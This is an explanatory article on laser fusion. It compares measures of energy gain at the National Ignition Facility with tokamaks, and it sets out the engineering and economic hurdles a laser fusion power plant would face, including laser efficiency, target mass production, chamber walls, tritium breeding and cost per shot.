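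NIF has no equipment for making electricity, so engineering gain is not a useful measure for it. Setting $\eta_{\text{elec}}$ to zero gives an engineering gain of −1 for every shot, whether or not the target ignites. Wurzel and Hsu therefore recommend wall-plug gain for today's experiments.

An ordinary steam plant converts about 40% of its heat to electricity, so it would have turned the December shot's 3.15 MJ of fusion energy into 1.26 MJ of electricity, less than the energy of the laser light alone. If the plant had also captured all of the light's energy as heat, it would have made 2.08 MJ of electricity, almost exactly the energy of the light but less than 1% of the electricity that went into the shot. The fusion energy alone from the April 2025 shot would have become 3.4 MJ of electricity, more than the energy of the light but still only about 1% of the electricity the laser used.

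Lawson already considered conversion to electricity in his 1955 report on what would make a fusion reactor "useful". He set the threshold at a gain of 2, not 1, because he assumed that a plant could convert a third of its energy to electricity. With a gain of 2, each unit of energy put into the fuel produces two more, giving three units of heat in total. A third of that is just enough to heat the next batch.

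### Is target gain a fair measure?

The case for target gain is that it separates the physics of fusion from the quality of the machinery that supplies the energy. Engineers can replace a wasteful laser without changing what happens inside the target. Wurzel and Hsu draw the boundary of scientific gain at the vacuum vessel for this reason. They also prefer scientific gain to fuel gain as a guide to the remaining physics risk, since fuel gain ignores the energy that never reaches the fuel. By this reasoning, the December result resolved the question NIF was built to investigate, and dividing by the electricity would have obscured that by including the inefficiency of a laser designed in the 1990s.

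Defenders add that the laser "wasn't designed to be efficient", as Herrmann told the panel, but to deliver as much energy as possible. Spaeth and colleagues support him, reporting that Livermore's designers compared many thousands of possible lasers to find the most energy and power at the lowest construction cost. Saving electricity would have been an odd priority, since 300 MJ is only 83 kilowatt-hours, worth perhaps 10 or 15 dollars.

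The designers did consider efficiency, though. According to another National Academies report, they sent each pulse through the same amplifiers several times partly to improve on a wall-plug efficiency of 0.2%. This arrangement also made the laser much smaller and cheaper, according to a 2009 paper by Arnold and colleagues. So the designers cared about efficiency where it saved money on construction, but they never attempted the efficiency that a power plant would need.

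Target gain also separates physics from machinery less cleanly than its defenders suggest. NIF converts its infrared light to ultraviolet because of how plasma behaves, but target gain excludes the energy lost in that conversion. If the denominator were the roughly 4 MJ of infrared light, the gain of the December shot would be about 0.8, and nobody would have announced breakeven. The light that enters the chamber is an obvious thing to measure, so target gain is not arbitrary, but a gain of 1 has no special physical meaning, and where it falls depends partly on convention.

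There is little disagreement about the facts. Critics object less to the ratio than to the use of "net energy" without saying which energy inputs and outputs are counted. Most people who hear that a fusion experiment produced net energy will assume that the facility produced more energy than it used. *Fusion Foolery*, a critical essay about the result, puts the input at 400 MJ and says that the yield would need to be a couple of orders of magnitude higher to approach "actual break-even". Abu-Shawareb and colleagues likewise warn in their own paper that a target gain above 1 does not imply a net energy gain in any practical sense.

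A hypothetical example in the essay also shows how easy it is to lose track of the boundary. It subtracts a shot's 400 MJ of input from its 700 MJ of output to get a net 300 MJ, then converts that to 100 MJ of electricity. But the input is electricity and the output is heat. At the same one-third efficiency, 700 MJ of heat makes only 233 MJ of electricity, so the plant would run at a loss. Even if it also recovered all its input as heat, it would make 367 MJ of electricity, still less than the 400 MJ it used.

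Critics of the phrase "net gain" seem right, but so do defenders of the experiment. Target gain is a good measure of whether a capsule ignited, but a poor measure of how close a facility is to supplying power. A report won't mislead readers if it gives both the 2.05 MJ of laser light that reached the target and the 300 MJ of electricity that powered the laser, in either order.

### Fusion's "Kitty Hawk moment"

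Wurzel and Hsu are closer to the critics on which milestone would matter most for energy. In their first paper, published before the December 2022 shot, they wrote that the "Kitty Hawk moment" for fusion would be a wall-plug gain of 1, not a fuel gain or scientific gain of 1. The phrase refers to the Wright brothers' first powered flight, made near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, in 1903. In their 2025 update, they treat scientific gain as the most relevant measure for experiments at NIF's present level and suggest wall-plug gain for machines that perform even better.

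NIF is far from net gain when measured against the electricity it uses. Each shot takes 300 MJ of electricity, so a wall-plug gain of 1 would require a fusion yield of 300 MJ and a target gain of nearly 150. Better implosions of the December capsule could not reach that yield, because burning all its fuel would release only about 73 MJ. NIF would need a much larger capsule, a much more efficient laser, or both.

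A wall-plug gain of 1 would not mean net electricity either. The engineering gain formula can be rewritten as $Q_{\text{eng}} = \eta_{\text{elec}}(Q_{\text{wp}} + \eta_E) - 1$. At a wall-plug gain of 1, a plant with a 10% efficient laser and a 40% efficient turbine would return only 44% of the electricity it used. It would need a wall-plug gain of 2.4 just to power its own laser. The comparison with the Wright brothers is therefore a little generous, since their aircraft did keep itself in the air.

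Scientific breakeven at the target is not enough for net electricity, and in principle it is not necessary either, because a machine that wastes very little could make net electricity without reaching it. Wurzel and Hsu give the example of a plant that delivers 90% of its recirculated electricity as heating and converts 95% of the energy that comes out back into electricity. With a scientific gain of only 0.5, it would have about 0.3 units of electricity to sell for every unit recirculated. No steam turbine comes near 95%, so this does not help laser fusion with deuterium and tritium.

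### Comparing lasers with tokamaks

Comparing NIF's gain with a tokamak's raises similar problems. Wurzel and Hsu give typical efficiencies for each approach: about 90% of the heating energy gets into the fuel in magnetic fusion, compared with about 0.9% in indirect-drive laser fusion. Fuel gain and scientific gain are therefore nearly equal in magnetic fusion, and researchers often call both "Q".

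A fuel gain of 10 therefore means very different things in a tokamak and in laser fusion. In a typical tokamak it would correspond to a scientific gain of 9, far beyond anything a tokamak has achieved. NIF's February 2021 shot had a fuel gain of almost 10 but a target gain of 0.09. Comparing fuel gains makes laser fusion look far ahead. Comparing scientific gains accounts for losses in the hohlraum but not in the laser.

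Total energy released is no better as a common measure. In 2023 the Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, released 69 MJ in one experiment, eight times as much as NIF's record shot, but its scientific gain was 0.37, less than a tenth of the NIF shot's 4.1. JET ran for seconds and needed heating throughout, whereas NIF's fuel burned in a single brief pulse.

Tokamak researchers also have more than one way to count the heating. A plasma that is still warming up absorbs some power to get hotter. Researchers at JET and the Japanese tokamak JT-60 subtracted this power from the absorbed heating when calculating fuel gain, which made the gain higher. The adjustment is reasonable for estimating how a steady plasma would perform, but it does not show how much energy the machine used.

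A laser experiment has to ignite its fuel to reach scientific breakeven and a tokamak does not, so in that sense breakeven with a laser requires solving more of the physics. But a tokamak at breakeven would probably be closer to producing power. With the typical heating efficiency of 0.7, its wall-plug gain would be about 0.7, or less if its magnets used a lot of electricity. A laser facility at breakeven would have a wall-plug gain of about 0.1 with the 10% efficient laser that Wurzel and Hsu expect for power plants, and about 0.007 with NIF's own laser.

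## What would a laser fusion power plant have to do that the facility cannot?

In NIF's best shot, the fusion yield was about 3% of the electricity the laser used. A power plant would have to fire several times a second for years, with each shot releasing about ten times as much fusion energy as the laser used in electricity. It would also have to make its own tritium.

Most of the demonstrated values below come from *Basic Research Needs Workshop on Inertial Fusion Energy*, the fullest official account of what is missing. Fusion Energy Sciences, the Energy Department's office for civilian fusion research, convened specialists in June 2022 and updated their findings after the December shot. Those values date from 2022–23, and researchers may have improved on some of them since.

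### The energy balance of a plant

Suppose a plant has a 2 MJ laser that fires ten shots a second and turns 10% of its electricity into light on the target. The targets have a gain of 100, and the plant's turbines convert 40% of the heat to electricity.

Each shot then uses 20 MJ of electricity and releases 200 MJ of fusion energy. At ten shots a second, the plant makes 2,000 megawatts (MW) of heat and 800 MW of gross electricity. The laser takes back 200 MW, which leaves 600 MW to sell. (This leaves out the heat from the laser light, which would add about 8 MW of electricity.)

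The share of its own electricity that a plant feeds back to the laser is

$$r = \frac{1}{\eta_{\text{elec}}\;\eta_E\,Q_{\text{sci}}}$$

where the symbols again stand for turbine efficiency, laser efficiency and target gain. The laser energy and the number of shots per second cancel out. What matters is the product of laser efficiency and target gain, which is the same thing as wall-plug gain. Fusion Energy Sciences uses the rule of thumb that this product should be at least about 10. The example plant scores exactly 10 and feeds back a quarter of its electricity.

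A plant with these turbines would start to produce net electricity at a product of 2.5. The table, which keeps the gain at 100 and changes only the laser's efficiency, shows why designers want a higher product.

| Laser efficiency | Efficiency × gain | Electricity for the laser (MW) | Electricity left to sell (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (NIF's laser) | 0.7 | about 2,900 | about −2,100 |
| 2.5% | 2.5 | 800 | 0 |
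| 5% | 5 | 400 | 400 |
| 10% | 10 | 200 | 600 |
| 20% | 20 | 100 | 700 |

Going from 5 to 10 adds 200 MW of electricity to sell, but going from 10 to 20 adds only 100 MW. A plant also needs some margin because the rule doesn't count the electricity used by pumps, cooling and the target factory.

For the December 2022 shot, this product was about 0.01, roughly a thousand times too low. The laser's efficiency accounts for a factor of about 15 and the target gain for about 65. The record shot of April 2025 reduced the shortfall to a factor of about 350, entirely through higher gain. A more efficient laser would not be enough on its own. With a 10% efficient laser and the record gain of 4.1, the example plant would make 33 MW of electricity and use 200 MW to run its laser.

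*Driver at 10 MJ and 1 shot/30min for inertial confinement fusion* (Sui and Lan, 2024) and Fusion Energy Sciences both give a target gain of 30 to 100, while Wurzel and Hsu think laser fusion will probably need 100 or more. A gain of 30 only works with a very efficient driver. At that gain, a 10% efficient laser would use more than 80% of the example plant's electricity, while a 30% efficient driver would use about 28%.

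### From one shot a day to ten a second

One 3.15 MJ shot a day averages about 36 watts of heat, roughly the output of a small light bulb. The example plant would produce about 55 million times as much, mostly because it would fire 864,000 targets a day. NIF's ten ignition shots up to October 2025 released about 42 MJ in total, which the plant would release in a fiftieth of a second.

NIF can carry out about one full-scale implosion a day, according to Fusion Energy Sciences. Sui and Lan say large lasers in general can fire three or four shots a day, and both sources give heat as a reason the rate is so low. Much of the energy from NIF's flashlamps warms the glass, which distorts the beam until the glass cools. Recharging the capacitors takes only a minute, so a bigger power supply would not help much.

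Target placement, like the amplifiers, is too slow for a power plant. Technicians mount each NIF target on a stalk and position it at the centre of the chamber, which would be impossible to do ten times a second. The final optics also need regular repair.

Firing reliably for years may be as hard as firing rapidly. At ten shots a second, the example plant would fire a million shots in 28 hours and a billion in a little over three years. The National Academies' *A Roadmap for Inertial Fusion Energy*, from 2013, proposed an intermediate machine that would build up to more than a million shots a year before anyone built a demonstration plant.

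| Requirement | What a plant needs | Best demonstrated by 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per beam at about ten shots a second | Several kilojoules, in hundreds of beams | About 100 joules |
| Continuous laser operation | About a billion shots | 100,000 shots at two a second, on a 750-joule laser |
| Target speed | 50–200 metres per second | 400 metres per second, one at a time |
| Accuracy of the laser on a moving target | About 25 micrometres | 28 micrometres, on a target moving at 5 metres per second |
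| Lifetime of the optics | Up to 10 billion shots | Hundreds of shots at high laser intensity |
| Chamber wall | Years of X-ray and neutron pulses | Concepts only |
| Tritium made per tritium burned | More than 1 | No integrated test |

### Lasers that waste less energy

Most designs for a laser plant replace NIF's flashlamps with laser diodes. A flashlamp emits white light, much of which the laser glass cannot use. Diodes emit close to the wavelength the glass absorbs, so more of their energy goes into the beam and less into heat. Gas blown over the glass can then carry away the remaining heat between shots.

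The HAPLS laser, which Livermore built for a research centre in the Czech Republic, already combines diodes with actively cooled glass and can fire ten times a second. But lasers of this type deliver only about 100 joules per pulse, so supplying 2 MJ would take 20,000 of them. Fusion Energy Sciences recommends building a single beamline of 3 to 10 kilojoules next, to test whether the design scales up.

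Nobody has yet optimised a gas-cooled glass laser for efficiency, and 10% with the cooling included is still a research goal. According to the assessment, a laser needs to be about 15% efficient to keep its share of the plant's electricity below 10%. By the formula above, staying below 10% at that efficiency would also require a target gain of about 170, so the 15% figure seems to be based on better targets than the example plant has.

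NIF's crystals convert laser light to ultraviolet well at one shot a day, but ten shots a second would heat them. Fusion Energy Sciences calls efficient conversion under those conditions an unsolved challenge.

The supply of diodes is an obstacle as well as their price, because one demonstration plant would need more laser diodes than the world makes in a year. It would need so many partly because laser glass holds energy only briefly, so the diodes have to deliver it in a short, powerful burst. Crystals of strontium fluoride with a little neodymium hold energy about three times as long, so a laser made from them would need about a third as many diodes. But the crystals amplify a narrower range of wavelengths, which could make it harder to control how the light interacts with the plasma.

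### Making and hitting the targets

A plant would shoot its targets into the chamber, track them in flight and steer the beams to meet them. Each target must travel fast so that its fuel stays frozen, at around 20 degrees above absolute zero, while it crosses a chamber at about 1,000°C. It doesn't need to slow down for the laser, because at 100 metres per second it moves only about a micrometre during a pulse of ten billionths of a second. The difficulty is predicting where it will be, because it covers ten centimetres in a thousandth of a second.

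The US company General Atomics built two kinds of target injector. Its gas gun fired capsules at 400 metres per second, but their positions varied by about a centimetre. Its magnetic accelerator launched dummy hohlraums at up to 57 metres per second, spinning them for stability. With magnets correcting their paths in flight, their positions varied by only 0.24 millimetres. That is accurate enough for a plant if the laser beams can correct for the small remaining error. However, both machines fired one target at a time, at room temperature.

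In a separate test, a small, low-power laser beam hit targets moving at 5 metres per second with an error of 28 micrometres. That is close to the accuracy a plant needs, but a plant's targets would move at least ten times faster, and the plant would have to steer hundreds of large, powerful beams. The Japanese company EX-Fusion has a device that can drop and track ten plastic beads a second. Researchers have shown speed, accuracy and repetition rate separately, but not together and not with frozen fuel.

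Manufacturing the targets may be harder. For NIF, technicians select acceptable capsules from a batch and examine each one closely. They fill a capsule slowly, then wait for the frozen fuel to form an even layer. The tritium's radioactivity evens out the layer by warming the thicker parts of the ice, but it takes 26 minutes to remove a little under two thirds of the remaining unevenness. The example plant would use 15,600 targets in that time, so it would need a huge stock of half-finished targets, all containing tritium. One proposal is to line the capsule with foam that soaks up liquid fuel, which would fill the capsule and form the layer in one step.

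A plant could not inspect every target as NIF does, so Fusion Energy Sciences expects that mass production will require much looser tolerances. NIF's experience suggests this will be difficult, since small pits and specks have repeatedly cut its yields. A plant's targets would need a gain of around 100 and a tolerance for flaws that no ignition target has yet shown.

### Optics and chamber walls

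The last optics before the target have to survive both the laser and the fusion reactions. Experiments on repeated laser damage extend to only 10,000 shots, for a few materials, and show that optics tolerate less intense light as the number of shots rises. Neutrons also create defects that darken the glass. Heating the glass might repair these defects, but some of the darkening is temporary, and researchers can easily miss it if they measure the glass only after irradiating it. This temporary darkening can be up to a hundred times stronger than the permanent darkening and can last from a fraction of a second to several minutes, so at ten shots a second the glass would never have time to clear between shots.

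Each shot in the example plant would release as much energy as about 48 kilograms of TNT. Most of that energy would leave as neutrons, which pass deep into the walls, so the shock would be much weaker than a chemical explosion's. The X-rays are a more immediate threat to the wall's surface because they are absorbed within a few micrometres, and in some designs they could melt unprotected steel.

Designers have proposed several kinds of protection. A thin gas in the chamber would absorb much of the X-ray energy, but the hot gas could damage the incoming target or interfere with the beams. A thick curtain of liquid metal or molten salt would shield the structure and renew itself, but its droplets would have to clear within a tenth of a second. Simple solid walls would make the laser easier to use but might not last long enough. LIFE, a Livermore design study that ended in 2013, expected to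 replace its chamber every two to four years.

Neutrons knock atoms out of place in the wall and leave helium behind, which makes metals brittle. Averaged over time, the damage in a laser plant is similar to that in a magnetic fusion plant. But it comes in bursts, when the rate is a million to ten million times higher. The material may partly recover between bursts, or the bursts may produce kinds of damage that steady irradiation does not. In Livermore's tests with pulsed ion beams, timing affected the damage in silicon carbide, while simulations for iron were less conclusive. At the time of the assessment, no neutron source could reproduce the conditions in a plant.

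### Breeding tritium

Tritium is radioactive, with a half-life of about 12 years, and hardly occurs in nature. The example plant would burn about 0.3 kilograms a day at full power, far more than any existing supplier could provide. It would have to make its own by surrounding the chamber with a "blanket" containing lithium, which produces tritium when it absorbs a neutron.

The margin for breeding tritium is thin because each fusion reaction consumes one tritium nucleus and produces only one neutron. Some neutrons escape through the openings for the laser beams, and the structure absorbs others. Designers therefore add beryllium or lead to the blanket, where one fast neutron can knock out a second. The blanket must produce slightly more tritium than the plant burns because some decays and some is lost in processing.

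The plant also has to recover the fuel that doesn't burn. At a burn fraction of 30%, the example plant would put about 1 kilogram of tritium into its targets each day and recover 0.7. At the 4.3% burn fraction of the December 2022 shot, it would need about 7 kilograms a day. Fusion Energy Sciences expects a good laser plant to burn 20–30% of its fuel, compared with 1–5% in magnetic fusion, so laser fusion could have an advantage here if the targets work as planned.

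Target design can also create problems for the fuel cycle. An early version of LIFE used hohlraums with a plastic backing. Each shot would have turned the plastic into hydrogen and carbon, producing several orders of magnitude more of them than fuel. The plant would have had to separate all of this material from the tritium, so the designers dropped the plastic.

At the time of the workshop, the United States had nowhere to test a complete blanket or fuel cycle. In October 2025, NucNet reported that the Energy Department's new fusion roadmap still listed breeding and handling fuel among the critical gaps, with actions planned to the mid-2030s. The department's *Energy Department Releases Finalized Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026) described the final version as a strategy for the "most rapid, responsible timeline in history". That version names a combined test facility for blankets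 and the fuel cycle, and a neutron source for testing materials.

### Which gaps need new physics?

Target gain is the clearest physics problem. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says that yields near 100 MJ are impossible with NIF's present laser, and the example plant needs 200 MJ from about the same amount of laser light. If 30% of the fuel burned, the plant's capsule would have to hold about nine times as much fuel as the December 2022 capsule. An indirect-drive target passes only about an eighth of the laser energy to the capsule, which makes it hard to compress that much fuel. Nobody has produced an implosion with a gain close to 100, though no known physical law rules it out.

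How pulsed neutrons affect materials is also partly a scientific question, because researchers can't yet predict it with confidence. Breeding tritium, by contrast, relies on well-known nuclear reactions. The hard part is building a blanket that captures enough neutrons, releases its tritium and doesn't corrode.

Laser efficiency, repetition rate and target injection are mostly engineering problems. The principles already work on small machines, but success is not assured. Going from 100 joules to 2 MJ, or from 100,000 shots to a billion, may expose problems that small machines do not have. The problems also interact. A gas that protects the wall may spoil the target, and a cheaper capsule may not ignite.

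Because these requirements interact, a higher gain would ease more than one of them. If the targets had a gain of 200 instead of 100, the plant could use a 5% efficient laser and still have an efficiency times gain of 10, or keep its laser and fire half as often for the same heat. However, each blast would be twice as large, so the chamber would need to be stronger.

### Could another design get there sooner?

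The workshop scored five approaches on a scale that NASA developed, from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a working system.

| | Indirect drive | Direct drive | Fast ignition | Heavy ions | Pulsed power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition and the gain a plant needs | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Mass production of targets | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Driver | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Target injection and tracking | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
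| Chamber and first wall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The panel voted on these scores and called them preliminary. Fusion Energy Sciences also warns that lasers score higher largely because the weapons programme has paid for decades of work on them, and that this doesn't make them inherently better suited to a plant. Wurzel and Hsu note that most private companies have chosen approaches with weaker results so far, because the companies expect those approaches to be easier to turn into an economical plant.

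Direct drive is the closest alternative to NIF's approach. It needs no hohlraum, so a plant would have less to make and clear away. It could also deliver five to six times as much of the laser's energy to the capsule. The main difficulty is that the beams must heat the capsule very evenly, but crossing beams can exchange energy in the plasma and scatter light away from the capsule. Simulations suggest that a laser with a wider spread of wavelengths would suppress most of these effects. Researchers have produced such light at small scale, but no direct-drive experiment has ignited.

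Krypton fluoride and argon fluoride gas lasers suit direct drive because they naturally produce short-wavelength light with a wide spread of wavelengths. Simulations indicate that they might reach high gain with less than 1 megajoule of laser energy. Their projected efficiencies are about 7% for krypton fluoride and 10% for argon fluoride, but the largest system had delivered only about 4 kilojoules by the time of the assessment, so these projections are a long extrapolation.

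Fast ignition uses one set of lasers to compress the fuel and another to ignite it by heating a small part with an extremely short pulse. This should need less compression for a given gain. One version would require more than 150 kilojoules in the short pulse, while present optics limit each beam to about 2 kilojoules. Its final mirrors would also have to be in the direct line of sight of the exploding target.

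Heavy-ion fusion replaces the laser with a particle accelerator. Accelerators can be more than 30% efficient and fire many times a second. They focus their beams with magnets, which avoids the damage that laser light does to glass optics. But ion beams have so far heated matter to less than 100 electronvolts, well under a tenth of the temperature ignition requires.

The most direct way to seek higher gain is to build a larger laser. Sui and Lan propose a 10 MJ machine and expect a gain of about 30 with indirect drive or 100 with direct drive. They assume that 45% of a 2-milligram fuel load burns with indirect drive and 30% of a 10-milligram load with direct drive. The highest fraction burned at NIF is about 12%, and Sui and Lan leave the detailed target designs to later work, so these gains are closer to goals than predictions. Water-cooled lamps would let the laser fire every half hour,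 which would be a great improvement for research but still 18,000 times slower than the example plant.

Pulsed power differs most from NIF's design. A bank of capacitors sends a huge current through a small metal cylinder of fuel, and the magnetic force crushes the cylinder. In the best-studied version, MagLIF, a laser first warms the fuel and a magnetic field helps keep the heat in. The fuel can then ignite at about a tenth of the pressure that a laser implosion needs.

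The best evidence for this approach is its efficiency. The Z machine at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico delivers more than 15% of its stored energy to the target, compared with about 0.7% at NIF. *Affordable, manageable, practical, and scalable (AMPS) high-yield and high-gain inertial fusion* (Alexander, Benedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan by the company Pacific Fusion for a machine with about three times Z's current. The machine would store about 80 MJ, and the company aims to release more fusion energy than that by the end of the decade, at a tenth of NIF's capital cost.

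That would be a much harder milestone than NIF's because it counts all the energy stored in the driver, but it would still be only about a tenth of what the rule of thumb requires. The case for reaching it rests on simulations that Alexander and colleagues checked against experiments on Z, and they are describing their own company's product. Simulations also led Livermore to expect ignition years before NIF achieved it, so a threefold jump in current could well produce results that the simulations don't predict. In July 2026, the company announced that a prototype built at Livermore had reached a milestone, according to POWER Magazine's *Pacific Fusion Says Pulsed-Power Prototype Hits Milestone at National Lab* (2026). A prototype of the electrical hardware can support the case for the driver, but it can't show whether the fuel will ignite.

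Pulsed power also trades some of the laser's problems for others. It needs no final optics or target injector, because a metal transmission line connects the target to the machine, but each shot destroys several feet of that line. A plant firing every ten seconds would have to clear the wreckage, install a new line and target, and restore the electrical connection between shots. Nobody had demonstrated this by 2022–23. Because the plant would fire so rarely, each shot would also have to release a lot of energy. One simulated design yields 7,000 MJ per shot, equivalent to about 1.7 tonnes of TNT, yet at that firing rate it would produce only about a third of the example plant's heat.

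## What would electricity from laser fusion have to cost?

A fusion plant can produce several times as much electricity as its laser uses and still lose money. Energy gain determines how much electricity is left to sell, and the amount per shot is small. In the example plant, a 200 MJ shot leaves 60 MJ, or 16.7 kilowatt-hours, for the grid. That electricity is worth $1.00 at $60 per megawatt-hour (MWh), or $1.67 at $100 per MWh.

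The dollar earned from each shot has to pay for the target, staff, repairs and the cost of building the plant. A plant that never stopped would fire about 315 million shots a year and earn $315 million at the lower price. Income would fall faster than yield, because the laser takes 20 MJ of electricity per shot whatever the yield. If flaws in the targets halved the yield, only 20 MJ would be left to sell, and each shot would earn 33 cents.

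### How cheap could a target be?

NIF's targets are far too expensive for a power plant. *How will you make fuel targets cheaply enough?*, a page by Inertia, a company that wants to commercialise Livermore's approach, puts them at hundreds of thousands of dollars each if the whole cost of the fabrication programme is divided by the few targets it makes. An older engineering study, *Cost-Effective Target Fabrication for Inertial Fusion Energy*, put the experimental targets of its day at about $2,500 each and the cost a power plant would need at 25 to 30 cents. The estimates for experimental targets probably differ so much because Inertia's includes all the programme's overheads and because ignition targets are harder to make. To suit a power plant, the cost would have to fall by a factor of about ten thousand from the older figure, or around a million from Inertia's.

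Most of that reduction would come from making targets in large numbers. Woodworth and Meier (1997) designed a target factory on paper and estimated that making each target would cost about 16 cents in total, or very roughly 30 cents in today's money. They acknowledged that nobody could yet mass-produce precise targets fast enough, but they had identified a scalable technique for every step. Goodin, Alexander and colleagues (2003), in *Demonstrating a Cost-Effective Target Supply for Inertial Fusion Energy*, assumed that a plant using 500,000 targets a day would need them to cost about 25 cents each.

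These figures are reasonable evidence that the cost of materials and machinery would not rule out cheap targets. They are weaker evidence that a factory could, at the same price, make capsules good enough to ignite reliably, which a power plant would need. Both papers appeared long before NIF's ignition shots, which showed how much a few pits or specks can reduce yield.

Inertia aims for less than $1 per target. It would replace the gold-lined uranium hohlraum with a lead one, stamped out much like ammunition, and coat tens of thousands of capsules at a time. It also plans to use a 10 MJ laser and a larger target with a theoretical yield of 300 MJ, and to give up some of that yield so that it can tolerate more flaws. This is sensible, but $1 per target would still be too much at low electricity prices. At 40% conversion, 300 MJ of fusion energy makes 33 kilowatt-hours, worth $2 at $60 per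 MWh. A 20% efficient laser would use more than 40% of that electricity, leaving about $1.17 worth to sell. The targets would have to cost well under $1, or the electricity would have to sell for much more than $60 per MWh.

### The economic gain factor

Targets are only one of the costs that can make a fusion plant unprofitable. *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants* (Whyte, Lo and colleagues, 2026) combines the main ones in a single ratio modelled on the Lawson criterion. This ratio, the economic gain factor, is a plant's income from selling energy divided by the combined cost of targets, replacing worn parts, construction, financing and fixed operations. A plant breaks even when the factor is 1.

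They express everything per square metre of the surface that surrounds the fuel, usually the inner wall of the chamber. All the fusion energy has to pass through this surface, and it wears the surface out. The plant therefore alternates between running until the wall fails and standing idle while workers replace it. The share of the time it can run is

$$U = \frac{1}{1 + L\tau/X}$$

where $L$ is the fusion power per square metre of wall, in megawatts, $\tau$ is the replacement time in years, and $X$ is the total energy that a square metre can take before it fails, in megawatt-years. The economic gain factor is then

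$$Q_{\text{econ}} = \frac{0.00876\,P\,\eta_{\text{net}}\,L\,U}{31.5\,c\,L\,U + (R/X)\,L\,U + aK}$$

The top line is income, in millions of dollars per square metre per year. $P$ is the price of electricity in dollars per MWh, after subtracting running costs that depend on output, and $\eta_{\text{net}}$ is the share of the fusion energy that the plant sells as electricity. On the bottom line, $c$ is the target cost per megajoule of yield, $R$ is the cost of replacing a square metre of wall, and $K$ is the cost of the whole plant per square metre of wall, both in millions of dollars. The factor $a$, which depends on the interest rate and the plant's lifetime, is the share of $K$ that the owner must pay each year. The two numbers convert units.

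In the base case, the plant sells 40% of its fusion energy as electricity at $100 per MWh, pays nothing for targets, costs $10 million per square metre and repays its loans over 30 years at 2% interest above inflation. At a fusion power of 4 megawatts per square metre, the wall lasts a little over nine months and takes five weeks to replace, so the plant runs 89% of the time. Its economic gain is about 1.6.

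A slow replacement would make this plant uneconomic without changing its energy gain. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, would need two years to replace its 740 shielding modules. If the base-case plant took that long, it would run only 28% of the time and its economic gain would fall to about 0.7.

Whyte and colleagues varied the inputs over wide ranges and found that a plant needs roughly 2 megawatts per square metre to break even financially. A plant run at lower power to make its wall last longer would earn too little to repay its construction cost. To reach an economic gain of 1.5 while running at least 80% of the time, a plant needs about 3 megawatts per square metre, and replacing the wall must take no more than about ten weeks.

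They also found that quick, cheap replacement matters more than durability. Once a wall lasts long enough for the plant to run about 90% of the time, making it tougher adds little. But cheap replacement would be hard to achieve. If the wall were solid steel a metre thick, the base-case cost would be $38,000 per tonne, compared with about $25,000 per tonne for an average American car and about $3.8 million for an airliner's engine. Nobody has built or replaced a working fusion wall of this kind, so the base-case cost is largely a guess.

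Worn walls and spent targets have the same effect in the formula because both are used up in proportion to the energy produced. Together they take the place of fuel costs. If walls cost nothing, targets in the base case would consume all the income at 1.1 cents per megajoule of yield, or about $2.20 for a 200 MJ target. For an economic gain of 1.5, the limit is about 0.2 cents per megajoule, or 40 cents for the same target. Adjusted for inflation, the 1997 estimate would still meet that limit. The 2003 paper's 25 cents is about 44 cents today, slightly over the limit, and a $1 target would be far over it.

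### Costs per shot in the example plant

The same formula gives rough accounts for the example plant. The plant sells 30% of its fusion energy, less than the base case, because its laser uses a quarter of the electricity. At 4 megawatts per square metre, the plant would need 500 square metres of wall and, at $10 million per square metre, would cost $5 billion. In the table, targets cost 25 cents each in today's money, a little below the 1997 estimate after inflation. The other values are those of the base case, except where the first column gives a different one.

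| Case | Targets | Replacing the wall | Construction, financing and fixed running costs | Total per shot | Break-even price per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid wall, 2% interest | $0.25 | $0.61 | $0.80 | $1.66 | about $100 |
| Solid wall, 8% interest | $0.25 | $0.61 | $1.59 | $2.45 | about $150 |
| Solid wall, two years to replace | $0.25 | $0.61 | $2.52 | $3.38 | about $200 |
| Liquid wall, 2% interest | $0.25 | – | $0.71 | $0.96 | about $60 |
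| Liquid wall, 8% interest | $0.25 | – | $1.41 | $1.66 | about $100 |

At $60 per MWh, each shot earns $1, so only the plant with a liquid wall and very cheap loans covers its costs. The liquid-wall rows are optimistic because they leave out any added cost of the flowing metal or salt and any downtime for repairs, even though the plant's final optics would still wear out.

The interest rate matters as much as the wall. Whyte and colleagues base their 2% on the US Federal Reserve's inflation target, which does not measure what lenders charge. They consider rates up to 5%, and investors in an unproven type of power station could well ask for more. The owner of a riskier plant pays higher interest, which pushes them to run it harder and take more technical risk. Whyte and colleagues therefore favour public loan guarantees for early plants.

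Whyte and colleagues call an economic gain above 1 "necessary, but insufficient". Their formula describes a mature plant in steady operation, assumes a constant electricity price, and leaves out taxes, breakdowns and the costs of development and dismantling. A plant with a gain slightly above 1 could therefore still be a poor investment, while one that stays below 1 has no prospect of profit. All the authors are affiliated with Rutherford Energy Ventures, a fusion consulting and investment firm, which is a reason for some caution about the base-case values. However, the formula's main lesson, that most plausible combinations lose money, does little to promote fusion investment.

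### What would the plant itself cost?

Evidence on capital cost is poor because nobody has built a fusion power plant. NIF cost roughly $3 billion to $3.5 billion, depending on the source, much of it for developing the laser. NIF is a research facility and lacks the repetition rate, tritium blanket and turbines of a power plant.

LIFE, Livermore's plant study, comes closest to a detailed cost estimate for indirect drive. Whyte and colleagues put the cost of one version at $5.7 billion in 2025 dollars for about 940 megawatts of electricity, or around $6 per watt. The $5 billion in the table above works out to about $8 per watt, mainly because the example plant sells a smaller share of its energy. But the LIFE figure comes from the low end of the study's cost range, and it is for a paper design, so it doesn't reflect the unexpected problems that come with construction.

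Woodruff (2026), in *A costing framework for fusion power plants*, describes a standard set of accounts, developed for the US energy research agency ARPA-E, that is meant to make cost estimates easier to compare. One account covers the main fusion machinery, which is the magnets in a tokamak and the laser in laser fusion. The laser's cost depends on its energy per pulse, repetition rate and efficiency. The framework itemises parts such as the pump sources, optics, power supplies and cooling, which makes it harder for a developer to hide an optimistic laser price inside a total. Woodruff also reports that for many fusion designs the buildings, turbines and other conventional parts cost more than the fusion core, so the power station would be expensive even if the laser were very cheap.

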